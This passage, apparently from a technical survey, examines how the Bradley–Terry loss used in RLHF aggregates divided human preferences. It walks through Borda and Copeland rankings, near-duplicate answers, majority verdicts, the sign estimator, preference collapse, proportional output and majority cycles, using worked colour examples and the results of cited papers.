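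Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for preference-based training with unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. These idealised conditions rule out problems caused by too little data or a weak model, so any remaining failure comes from the loss itself.

### Why the loss ranks answers by Borda score

Take one prompt, and let $P(A \succ B)$ be the share of people who prefer A to B. If every pair comes up equally often, training minimises

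$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{A \neq B} P(A \succ B)\,\log \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),$$

where the sum counts each pair in both orders. At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative with respect to $r(A)$ is zero. That gives one equation for each answer:

$$\sum_{B \neq A} \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) \;=\; \sum_{B \neq A} P(A \succ B).$$

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for A, and the right side is the number A actually gets. Training therefore matches each answer's total wins, but not necessarily its result against any particular rival.

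Adding one half to both sides, as if each answer also tied with itself, makes the left side $f(r(A))$, where $f(t)=\sum_B \sigma(t-r(B))$ is the same function for every answer. This function always increases with $t$, so an answer with more wins has a higher score.

Developers may also add a small penalty on large scores, because scores can grow without limit when everyone agrees. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) showed that, with this penalty, an answer's average win rate equals the predicted rate plus a small multiple of its score. Both terms increase with the score, so ranking answers by score still gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

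Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929, and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry assumed that each contestant really had a single strength. When raters want different things, no such strength exists, but the equation still determines the scores.

### Fitting the colour example

Three of the five people in the colour example rank blue first and the other two rank it last, so blue wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival. Red wins 40% against blue and all of them against green. With green's score set to zero, the equations for blue's score $b$ and red's score $r$ are

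$$\sigma(b)+\sigma(b-r)=1.2, \qquad \sigma(r)+\sigma(r-b)=1.4.$$

The solution is about 1.24 for blue and 1.55 for red.

| Comparison | Share of people | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |

The model is wrong about all three pairs, although it gets each option's total right. Its predictions add up to 140% for red and 120% for blue, the same as the actual results. It predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but 60% actually prefer blue.

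Green causes the error, as it does in the Borda count. No three scores can fit red's unanimous win over green, blue's 60% win over green, and blue's margin over red all at once. The scores with the lowest loss wrongly put red above blue, though giving both a score of 1.39, so that they tie, would raise the loss by less than 1%.

More data doesn't help. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the loss equals a constant plus the average gap between the true preference shares and the predicted ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and weighted by how often each pair comes up. With enough data, training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true shares by this measure. In the colour example, that model ranks red first, so a million raters who split the same way as the five would produce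 the same scores. A small sample might rank blue first by chance, but a large one almost never would.

The next stage of training can turn this small error into a large one. If the reference model gives the three colours equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1, the score gap of 0.31 between red and blue makes the trained model give red about 21 times as often as blue. It gives red about 95% of the time, although three in five people prefer blue.

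### When the scores do agree with the majority

The loss recovers every preference share correctly, and so every majority, when the shares fit a Bradley–Terry model. They fit only if the odds of A over B, multiplied by the odds of B over C, equal the odds of A over C. In the colour example, the odds of blue over red are 1.5, and the odds of red over green are infinite because everyone prefers red. The odds of blue over green would therefore have to be infinite, but they are 1.5.

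Pukdee and colleagues found that comparisons always follow a Bradley–Terry model if the winning and losing answers come independently from two separate sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to come from the winning source than from the losing one. A developer can arrange this by taking winning answers from a "good" generator and losing answers from a "bad" one, but the scores then describe the difference between the two generators and contain no information about disagreement among people.

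A Condorcet winner gets more than half of the votes against every rival, so its Borda score is above one half, which is the average over all answers. Minimizing the loss can therefore rank it below first place but not last, even when the fit is poor.

A large enough majority is also safe. If a share $s$ of people rank the same answer first, that answer wins at least $s$ of its comparisons. Its strongest possible rival beats every other answer unanimously and gets the remaining $1-s$ against the favourite. With $m$ answers compared equally often, the favourite is sure of the highest score only if

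$$s > \frac{m-1}{m}.$$

With three answers, this means more than two thirds, which is why 60% was not enough for blue. With ten answers, it means more than 90%. These thresholds are for the worst case, in which the majority all rank the same answer second, and the minority all rank that answer first and the favourite last. A smaller majority is usually enough when the minority disagree among themselves about the other answers.

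A majority that knows how the scores work can also get its answer by misstating its preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have a reason to do this. Suppose the three people who like blue best, and don't much care about the other two colours, falsely said that they preferred green to red. Red would then win only 40% of its comparisons with each rival, and blue would come first. Raters would need to have a stake in the result and guess what others think, so this is unlikely among paid contractors. It is more plausible when users' own clicks train the model.

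### How the choice of comparisons changes the winner

So far every pair of answers has come up equally often. In practice, the language model that writes the answers produces some kinds more often than others. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem for this case. If both answers in a pair come independently from a distribution $D$, the loss ranks answers by

$$\mathrm{Borda}(A) = \sum_B D(B)\,P(A \succ B),$$

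with a value of one half for A against itself. An answer's score now depends on how it does against the answers that the sampling model tends to write.

Let $g$ be green's share of the sampled answers. Blue leads red by 0.1 on the part of the sample that is blue or red, and trails by 0.4 on the part that is green, so

$$\mathrm{Borda}(\text{blue}) - \mathrm{Borda}(\text{red}) = 0.1(1-g) - 0.4g = 0.1 - 0.5g.$$

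Blue comes first if less than a fifth of the sampled answers are green, and red comes first if more than a fifth are. The proportions of blue and red don't matter. Two developers could therefore hire the same five people, collect unlimited data and still train models that favour different colours, because one sampled more green answers.

This gives some reason for optimism. If nobody would want green from a modern model, it will rarely appear in the sample, and the majority's preference between red and blue will decide the result. A second round of training could also correct the first. Once the model had learned to avoid green, new comparisons sampled from it would contain almost no green, and a reward model fitted to them would rank blue above red. But green isn't a useless answer in this example, since two people in five prefer it to blue. Contested subjects are likely to have many answers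 like this, which some people rank in the middle and others rank last.

In some datasets, the two answers aren't drawn independently, so the ranking needn't follow any Borda score. If nobody compared blue with green, the loss could fit the other two pairs separately and produce the majority's ranking: blue, red, green. If nobody compared blue with red, red would come out far ahead of blue. In the InstructGPT project, raters ranked whole sets of answers, which gives every pair in a set equal weight and so comes close to the original theorem's conditions.

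### Near-copies of the same answer

Paraphrases can unintentionally change the mix of answers. Each paraphrase is one more answer that the others are compared with, so an answer that does well against a much-paraphrased one rises in the ranking.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method is vulnerable to this, using a population of three groups:

| Group | Share | Order of preference |
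|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | a, b, c |
| 2 | 30% | c, a, b |
| 3 | 30% | b, c, a |

Each person chooses with some randomness, so a beats b with 64% of the votes, b beats c with 64%, and c beats a with 55%. Answer a has the highest Borda score. Adding an exact copy of c puts b in the lead, because b does well against c and a does badly against it, even though the copy adds no information about anyone's preferences. The three answers form a majority cycle, so neither result overrules a clear majority winner, but the example shows how arbitrary the top score can be.

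In the colour example, extra copies of an answer can help the majority. If five answers are variants of blue or red and only one is green, green makes up a sixth of the answers, which is low enough for blue to come first. Extra copies of green would have the opposite effect.

Exact copies are easy to merge before training, but near-copies are harder to handle. Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how unusual it is. They represent answers as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and an answer's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. They then multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both answers.

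For example, suppose three answers sit at corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside one of the answers weighted 0.375 splits that answer's region, leaving the original with 0.025 and giving the copy 0.395. The other two weights fall only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. The researchers prove that, if people's opinions vary smoothly across the space, a copy's effect on the scores under this weighting becomes arbitrarily small as the copy gets closer to the original.

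Procaccia and colleagues tested the idea on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and acted as three types of rater, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. Under the standard loss, descriptions that focused on romance had the highest average score, but art overtook romance when near-copies were added to the dataset. Under the weighted loss, the averages stayed roughly the same. This shows that the problem can occur with text and a neural network, but the raters were simulated, and the researchers say the test doesn't show how common harmful near-copies are. Their proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas in real datasets an answer may appear only once, so they suggest grouping similar answers first.

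The weighted loss still produces a Borda ranking, but the weights replace the sampling frequencies. In the colour example, blue comes first only if green's region covers less than a fifth of the space. The method therefore makes the result stable but doesn't ensure that it follows the majority. Halpern and colleagues add that the result now depends on how the developer represents the answers and measures the distance between them, and raters have no say in either.

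### Which raters have the most influence

The Borda theorem describes how averaging affects answers. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) finds that the loss also gives raters unequal weight.

They describe each answer by a list of numerical features and each rater $i$ by a list of weights $\theta_i$, which states how much that rater cares about each feature. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives the rater's utility for the answer. If the feature differences $X$ between compared answers follow a normal distribution centred on zero, training finds weights proportional to

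$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[w_i\,\theta_i\big], \qquad w_i = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X\cdot\theta_i)\,\big(1-\sigma(X\cdot\theta_i)\big)\big].$$

The quantity inside $w_i$ measures how unpredictable the rater's choice is. It is 0.25 for a rater who would choose each answer half the time, 0.09 for one who would pick the same answer nine times out of ten, and about 0.01 for one who would pick the same answer 99 times out of 100. The loss therefore gives undecided raters more weight, and confident raters less, than a plain average of everyone's utilities would.

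A rater's total influence levels off above zero as their preferences get stronger, so the paper goes too far when it concludes that the most confident raters are ignored in the limit. Total influence is $w_i$ times the strength of the rater's preferences, and as the strength grows, the weight shrinks at about the same rate. On a scale where a fairly undecided rater has strength 1 and influence 0.21, a rater with strength 10 has influence 0.39, and one with strength 100 has 0.40.

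Whether the ceiling on influence is a fault depends on the standard. Aouad and colleagues want training to maximise average utility, which means a person who cares ten times as much should have ten times the influence. Majority rule gives each person one vote however much they care, so the ceiling brings the loss closer to majority rule. The loss still departs from majority rule by giving people with mild preferences little influence.

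In an example from Aouad and colleagues, most users slightly prefer an answer to the alternative, by one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, and a minority strongly dislikes it. If the majority is 70%, the standard method scores the answer higher than the alternative, no matter how strongly the minority dislikes it. Aouad and colleagues count this as a failure because the minority loses far more than the majority gains, but it is the right result if the goal is to represent what most users prefer.

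A 70% majority with a mild preference wins only narrowly against a minority that never wavers. People with a one-point preference choose their favourite only 73% of the time, so the majority's favourite gets only about 51% of the recorded votes. With a 65% majority, it would get about 48%, and the alternative would score higher. In this example, the majority needs to be about 68% of the population to win. Random choices don't change which side wins when everyone is equally likely to make them, but here they take many more votes from the majority than from the minority.

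### When a reward model can't score answers freely

The Borda theorem assumes that training can set each answer's score separately. A real reward model has to score texts that nobody has judged, so it calculates scores from features of the text. As a result, changing one answer's score changes the scores of others. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as when only the last layer of a reward model is trained.

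Ge and colleagues proved that when responses' scores are tied together by shared features, the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of similar losses can fail pairwise majority consistency. They can even overrule a unanimous preference, including when every rater has compared every pair. This can't happen when each response's score can be chosen freely. If everyone prefers A to B, then A beats every rival at least as often as B does, so A has the higher Borda score.

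A version of their counterexample has three main answers, each with two features. For 60% of people, an answer's value is the sum of its features. The other 40% care only about the first feature and want it as low as possible. Each main answer also has a near-copy. The near-copy of answer c, called c′, has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second.

| Answer | Features | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
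|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| b | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.001, 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.0003 |

(The copies of a and b have 0.001 less of the first feature than the originals.)

Everybody prefers c′ to c, but the reward model scores c higher. The two groups disagree about a, b and c, and the scores that best fit their disagreement happen to equal about 0.27 times the first feature, with almost no weight on the second. Since c′ has less of the first feature, it scores lower than c. The unanimous comparison could correct this, but the two answers are so alike that the comparison barely affects the loss.

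In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) compare the mechanism to a limited budget. Disagreement keeps the fitted weights from growing, and minimizing the loss allocates the limited weight to comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences in features. They show that the same thing can happen with only one rater if a developer caps the size of the weights directly.

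Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can persist even with a more flexible reward model. For scores that are polynomials of degree $d$ in the features, they construct a counterexample with only three raters and $d(d+1)+2$ answers, or 112 answers at degree 10. They also prove that unanimity can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

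These counterexamples show that a guarantee is missing, but they give little indication of how much harm results. Each depends on a pair of almost identical answers, and few users would notice which one they received. The theorems also don't cover reward models that learn their features during training, and many reward models do.

### What balanced data can restore

Hollender and Kraiczy then show that a better choice of comparisons can help. They treat each comparison as an arrow in the space of features, pointing from one answer to the other. If the arrows point in all directions equally often and have the same length, the standard loss with a weighted-sum reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about answers that nobody compared. The proof assumes that at least two raters have different tastes and that each rater's preferences also follow a weighted sum of the features.

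Both conditions on the arrows matter. The researchers give an example in which the directions are uniform but the lengths vary, and minimizing the loss again gives a result that contradicts a preference all users share. A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each feature difference by its length before calculating the loss. Covering all directions is harder and may require reweighting existing comparisons or collecting new data.

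Even this ideal dataset doesn't restore pairwise majority consistency. With two features, suppose that 60% of people care only about the first and 40% only about the second. Under the ideal conditions, the Bradley–Terry loss weights the two features 60 to 40. The two groups disagree on half of all comparisons. On about 37% of those, or roughly 19% of all comparisons, the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that most people like less. Unlike the counterexamples to unanimity, these errors aren't confined to near-copies.

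Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. Majority consistency would require the reward model to ignore the second feature when 51% of people care about the first, and to ignore the first when only 49% do. They suggest that in many applications a compromise between the groups may be better. That is a reasonable argument for a model that serves a divided public, and the minority in this example gets its way on a share of disputes close to its share of the population. But compromise is a different aim from representing what most users prefer, because most users don't get their preferred answer on the comparisons where the compromise favors the minority.

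### A rule that keeps both guarantees

Ge and colleagues show that unanimity and majority consistency are compatible if a developer gives up minimising a loss over everyone's votes. Their alternative starts from an answer's Copeland score, the number of rivals it beats by majority. In the colour example, blue has a score of 2, red has 1 and green has 0.

The rule fills the places in a ranking from the top. First place goes to the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that some weighted sum of features could put first. Second place goes to the highest-scoring remaining answer that could come second, given the first choice, and so on. The rule allows only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues call it "leximax Copeland subject to PO", where PO stands for Pareto optimality, economists' term for respecting unanimity.

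The rule provably satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency and majority consistency. If the top answer gains support, it stays on top, as many people would expect of any fair vote. A computer can find the ranking quickly by solving a series of small linear programmes, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints.

Applying the rule requires knowing which way the majority leans on each pair and which preferences are unanimous, and a dataset with one judgement per comparison contains neither. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating them from samples, or inferring each rater's full ranking from a few choices. They present the rule as a way to understand and compare training methods, and did not aim to outperform existing ones.

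Nasipuri and colleagues also use a linear programme, to calculate their corrections to individual scores. They prove that any solution respects unanimity, Condorcet winners and, when majority preferences form no cycle, the majority's choice on every pair. But each correction applies to only one particular answer, so when the trained model writes a new one, its score depends on the features alone.

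## Training on majority verdicts instead of pooled votes

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss already produces the majority's ranking when the data contain one verdict for each pair of answers, so a developer may not need a new rule. They use this to explain why RLHF works well in practice although it fails nearly every majority test in theory.

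### How a verdict changes the loss

Suppose several people have judged every pair. Before training, the developer takes a majority vote on each pair and records only the winner, so a 60–40 split enters the data as 100–0. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{A \neq B} M(A,B)\,\log \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),$$

where $M(A,B)$ is 1 if a majority prefers A to B and 0 otherwise. The only change from the standard loss is that $M$ replaces the share of people who prefer A.

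Setting the derivative for each score to zero, as in the proof of the Borda result, gives

$$\sum_{B \neq A} \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) = \sum_{B \neq A} M(A,B).$$

The right side is now the number of rivals A beats by majority, called A's Copeland score, instead of A's total share of the votes. An answer with more majority wins therefore gets a higher score. Among $n$ answers, a Condorcet winner comes first because it beats all $n-1$ rivals, while every other answer loses to it and so beats at most $n-2$.

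The proof also needs the small penalty on large scores from the previous section, because a Condorcet winner's score would otherwise grow without limit.

In the colour example, training on majority verdicts puts blue first, whereas training on pooled votes put red first. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores, blue gets 1.76, red 0 and green −1.76.

Majority verdicts also make the winner independent of which answers the developer samples. Red overtook blue under pooled votes once more than a fifth of the sampled answers were green, but blue wins all its comparisons under majority verdicts, so it comes first no matter how common green is.

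These results assume that training can set each answer's score freely. Ge and colleagues had already studied the same loss when scores are weighted sums of fixed features. According to Xiao and colleagues, the loss still satisfies pairwise majority consistency in that case, but not the other guarantees.

### One rater is not a majority

The explanation of RLHF's success assumes that exactly one person judges each pair. Every pair's vote is then unanimous, so the standard loss and the majority-verdict loss are the same. If one answer won all its recorded comparisons, it gets the highest score. This assumption is fairly realistic, since most of the InstructGPT comparisons had a single judge.

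But the theorem is about the winner in the recorded labels, which may differ from the winner in the population. When the population splits 60–40 between two answers, a single label records the minority's view 40% of the time, and these errors add up when an answer has to win several comparisons to come first.

The table shows what happens in the colour example if a separate, randomly chosen panel judges each pair. Everybody prefers red to green, so the result depends on blue's two comparisons.

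| Raters per pair | Blue comes first | Red comes first | All three tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 25 | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| 101 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

If a different rater judges each pair, red comes first more often than blue. In about a quarter of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three colours tie, even though nobody prefers green to red. If the same person judges all three pairs, the data contain that person's ranking, and blue comes first 60% of the time. OpenAI's procedure was closer to the second method, because each rater ranked a whole set of answers.

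Single labels work much better when people largely agree. If 95% of people preferred blue to each rival, single labels from separate raters would rank blue first about 90% of the time. This may be part of why RLHF does well on prompts where one answer is clearly better, but it doesn't help on prompts where people disagree.

A more serious problem is that a reward model has to generalise. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 prompts that all offer essentially the same three choices, and one person judges each pair on each prompt. A reward model that generalises across these prompts will give blue, red and green the same scores every time. The dataset contains about 600 labels for blue over red and 400 for red over blue, and the standard loss fits these shares just as if 1,000 people had judged a single prompt, so red comes first again. The model could match the individual verdicts only by memorising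 each pair, and then it would have learned nothing useful about new answers.

RLHF agrees with majority rule when each pair gets only one label, but Xiao and colleagues call this agreement "largely incidental", a result of saving money. They recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair take a majority vote before training, and they name the extra labels this requires as the main limitation of their work. Identifying a 60% majority correctly 95% of the time takes about 65 raters per pair, and a 51% majority takes nearly 7,000. A developer on a fixed budget who pays for more raters per pair can label fewer pairs.

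Nor does a majority vote correct a bias that raters share, such as one towards longer answers.

### Counting wrong predictions

The sign estimator, the method that Aouad and colleagues propose, doesn't need several labels for the same pair. It keeps the pooled data and replaces the standard loss, also known as cross-entropy, with a 0–1 loss. This loss counts the recorded choices that the reward model gets wrong:

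$$\mathcal{L}_{0\text{–}1}(r) = \Pr\big[\,r(x,y_w) < r(x,y_l)\,\big],$$

where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are again the preferred and rejected answers. The size of the score gap no longer matters, only its direction. In the dataset of 1,000 similar prompts, scoring blue above red contradicts 400 labels and scoring red above blue contradicts 600, so blue comes out ahead. Here, generalising across similar prompts helps the majority.

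The method also gets the original colour example right. The ranking blue, red, green contradicts four of the fifteen individual comparisons. The ranking red, blue, green contradicts five, and every other ranking contradicts at least six. Voting theorists call the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes the Kemeny ranking. It always puts a Condorcet winner first, because moving that answer to the top from any lower place would reduce contradictions.

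Aouad and colleagues have a different goal, which is to find the answer with the highest average utility. They show that the majority's choice reveals it if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Write a person's utility for A as the population average $\bar u(A)$ plus a personal deviation $\varepsilon(A)$, and let $t = \bar u(A) - \bar u(B)$. The share of people who choose A is

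$$g(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(t + \varepsilon(A) - \varepsilon(B)\big)\big].$$

Symmetry means that a deviation in one direction is as common as an equal deviation in the other. When the averages are equal, $t$ is zero and the deviations balance, so half of the people choose A. This share rises with $t$, so more than half choose A exactly when A has the higher average utility. Bell-shaped distributions of taste, which economists often assume, are symmetric in this way.

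When the condition fails, the sign estimator ranks answers by the majority of recorded choices. In the example that Aouad and colleagues use to criticise the standard method, it therefore gives the higher rank to the answer that 70% of people mildly prefer. When there are only two answers, training with the sign estimator's loss or the standard loss always ranks the same one higher.

They can differ when there are more answers. In the balanced dataset from the previous section, 60% of people care only about one feature and 40% only about another. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the standard loss goes against the majority on about 19% of comparisons, but its 60–40 weighting equals the average of everyone's weights, so it gets average utility right. The sign estimator puts all the weight on the first feature and agrees with the majority every time. In this example, the sign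 estimator better represents what most users prefer, but it gets average utility wrong, which is what it was designed to estimate.

The method can require a lot of data. Aouad and colleagues prove that, when scores are weighted sums of features, the error in the direction of the fitted weights shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for many standard statistical methods. Earlier methods for equally general populations had rates of about $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. At that rate, halving the error with only ten features would take about a thousand times as much data.

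Minimising the 0–1 loss exactly is also computationally intractable in general. The loss changes only in jumps, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow. Aouad and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve that they make steeper as training proceeds. They avoid the usual substitute, the logistic loss, because using it would lead back to the standard method.

The researchers tested the estimator on 200 "digital twins", each a language model's imitation of a real person in the US who had answered about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted 2,880 weights to each twin and treated the average weights across twins as the population's true preferences.

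With 200,000 simulated choices, the angle between the fitted weights and the true average was 63° under the standard loss and 41° under the sign estimator. The fitted weights disagreed with the population's preferences on about 12% of pairs under the standard loss and 8% under the sign estimator. The sign estimator also outperformed a method that tracks each rater's identity and sorts raters into two, three or five groups.

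The improvement is substantial, and the researchers did not force the twins' tastes to be symmetrical. But no real people compared the answers, and the twins may disagree with each other less than people do, since two twins' preferences differed by only about 10 percentage points on average. The test also measured agreement with average utility, not with majorities.

### How a minority can disappear

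A method that always finds the majority's favourite still doesn't determine how often the trained model should give it. If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives two answers equally often, training on pooled votes turns a 60–40 split into about 98–2, and training on majority verdicts makes the output even more one-sided. In the colour example, the gap of 1.76 would make the trained model give blue about 40 million times as often as red.

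The penalty on large scores determines the size of that gap, which doesn't depend on the size of the majority. A 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same verdict, so both would leave the minority with practically nothing.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by partly the same team, uses the term "preference collapse" for extreme cases in which training virtually disregards minority preferences. It attributes the collapse to the reference model, whose imbalances carry over into the trained model even if the reward model is perfect. If the reference model gives B 99 times as often as A, and β is 1, a 60% preference for A raises A's share of the output only from 1% to about 1.5%, so the majority's preference nearly disappears.

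To see how common such imbalances are, the researchers examined pairs of answers written by Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. The reference model usually made one answer in a pair overwhelmingly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest length is one cause. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so it usually falls exponentially as the text gets longer.

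This evidence probably overstates how often opinions disappear, because it compares two exact texts. A model can word the same opinion in many ways, so it can express that opinion often even if each wording is very unlikely. A better test would add up the probabilities of all the answers that take the same side.

### Matching the split among people

Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching as a remedy. The aim is for the model to give answers in the proportions that the reward model implies:

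$$\pi(A) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{\sum_B e^{r(B)}}.$$

For two answers with a 60–40 split, the output is then also split 60–40. The researchers replace the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, so that training maximises $\mathbb{E}[r(A) - \log \pi(A)]$. A rare answer gets a large bonus, which shrinks as the model gives that answer more often. At the optimum, $r(A) - \log \pi(A)$ is the same for every answer, which gives the formula above. The researchers prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the result, no other bonus that depends only on an answer's probability gives this formula.

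In practice, the bonus also encourages nonsense, because almost all possible strings of text are meaningless and the reward model doesn't score them reliably. OPT-1.3B, another small model from Meta, stopped writing natural text when the researchers trained it this way. They then restricted the bonus to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

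By the researchers' measure, the restricted version reduced the mismatch between the models' preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and by 41% for OPT-1.3B. But the Llama model's answers grew from an average of 108 tokens (pieces of words) to 254, and the researchers measured less variety in them. The tests compared the models with a reward model, not with people.

That difference matters when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit people's preferences. In the colour example, the scores from pooled votes would produce red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%, even though 60% of people like blue best, 40% like red best and nobody likes green best. Xiao and colleagues (2025) propose dividing people into groups whose preferences do fit the model, matching each group's preferences separately, and averaging the results by group size. In this example, that reproduces the split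 of first choices. They show that standard RLHF doesn't generally do this, and they suggest estimating the target from how often people rank each answer first.

Pairwise comparisons don't always reveal first choices. Suppose half of the people rank three answers A–B–C and the other half C–B–A. Every pair splits 50–50, and nobody likes B best. If half instead ranked them B–A–C and the other half C–A–B, every pair would still split 50–50, but half the people would like B best.

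Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work around this by calculating the largest share of first choices that each answer could have. Everyone who likes A best prefers it to every rival, so A's share of first choices can't be larger than its share of the votes in its worst comparison:

$$u_A = \min_{B \neq A} P(A \succ B).$$

The method gives each answer with a probability proportional to this limit. In the colour example, the limits are 60% for blue, 40% for red and zero for green. They add up to 100%, so they equal the true shares of first choices. In the example where every pair splits 50–50, each limit is 50%, so the model gives each of the three answers a third of the time, even though A is the favourite of half the population.

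The researchers call their standard population-proportional alignment. It requires the probability of an answer to be at least some guaranteed fraction of the share of people who like it best. They point out that if a method always gives the winning answer, a few people changing their preference in a close vote can completely reverse the output. The same shift would barely change a proportional model's output.

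Their method also restricts what a group can gain by lying. With pooled votes, the people who like blue best could make it win by falsely claiming to prefer green to red. Under their method, the same lie would raise green's limit from zero to 40% and cut blue's share of the output from 60% to 43%.

Proportional output conflicts directly with majority rule, however. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both satisfy their standard and always give the Condorcet winner. In the colour example, a model that always answers blue gives red's supporters nothing, and a model that sometimes answers red departs from the majority's choice. The researchers therefore add an adjustable setting $k$:

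$$\pi(A) \propto u_A\, e^{k u_A}.$$

At $k = 0$, the output is proportional. At $k = 10$, blue's share rises from 60% to about 92%, and as $k$ grows further, the model approaches always giving blue.

A test of this trade-off used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Based on these rankings, people would prefer RLHF's recommendation to a randomly picked film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the fully proportional method. Raising $k$ closed the gap but also removed the guarantee for people with less popular favourites.

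The trade-off was much smaller when the researchers trained a small language model on ordinary written prompts, using GPT-4.1 to simulate the raters' choices. On prompts where some raters wanted expert answers and others wanted simpler ones, the simulated raters preferred the trained model to the original 76% of the time with the proportional method and 77% with DPO. The two methods also gave similarly proportional answers, although the researchers warn that GPT-4.1 sorted answers into groups imperfectly, which may have hidden some of the difference.

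## When no answer beats every other

Many of the methods so far try to find the Condorcet winner, the answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. Sometimes there isn't one, even though every rater has a clear and stable ranking. Take three answers and three equal groups of people:

| Group | Share | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One third | A, B, C |
| 2 | One third | B, C, A |
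| 3 | One third | C, A, B |

Three equal groups of users rank answers A, B and C differently. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These preferences form a majority cycle, so whichever answer a model gives, two thirds of users prefer the same alternative.

No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scores with the lowest loss are all equal, so the reward model predicts a 50–50 split on every pair. Training on majority verdicts doesn't help, since each answer beats one rival and loses to the other.

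In practice, the scores won't be exactly equal. With 2,048 comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs, chance typically separates two scores by about 0.06. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often, a penalty weight of 0.1 makes the trained model give the higher-scoring answer about 1.8 times as often as the other, and a weight of 0.01 makes it more than 300 times as often. Maura-Rivero and colleagues saw this effect when they used RLHF to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons of three colours that formed a cycle like this one. The model ended up giving one arbitrary colour practically every time.

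### What a score can represent

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) studied when answers can be scored so that the majority's choice in each pair gets the higher score, by any margin. Their paper, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, proves that if no pair is tied, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, one answer must beat all the others. That answer gets the highest score, and repeating this step with the remaining answers scores the rest.

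Checking answers three at a time is enough to tell whether majority preferences contain a cycle. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If a majority also prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. Otherwise A, C and D do. By the same reasoning, longer cycles also contain a cycle of three.

The theorem shows when suitable scores exist, but training may not find them. In the colour example, such scores exist, but training with the standard loss still ranks red first.

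A cycle also needn't affect the best answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle, and a fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. No score can get every pair right, but a score can still put the fourth answer first. Since a user usually sees only one answer, a cycle further down the ranking does little harm. A cycle at the top is more serious because it leaves no Condorcet winner.

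### Whether cycles become near certain

A second theorem from Liu and colleagues seems to make cycles almost unavoidable. If $m$ raters each rank $n$ answers, then under their assumptions

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The quantity that grows is $n$, the number of answers. The number of raters stays fixed at three or more, and in the general version of the theorem the constants depend on it. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe the result as a cycle becoming near certain as the pool of raters grows. That is a different claim, and it is false under the theorem's own assumptions.

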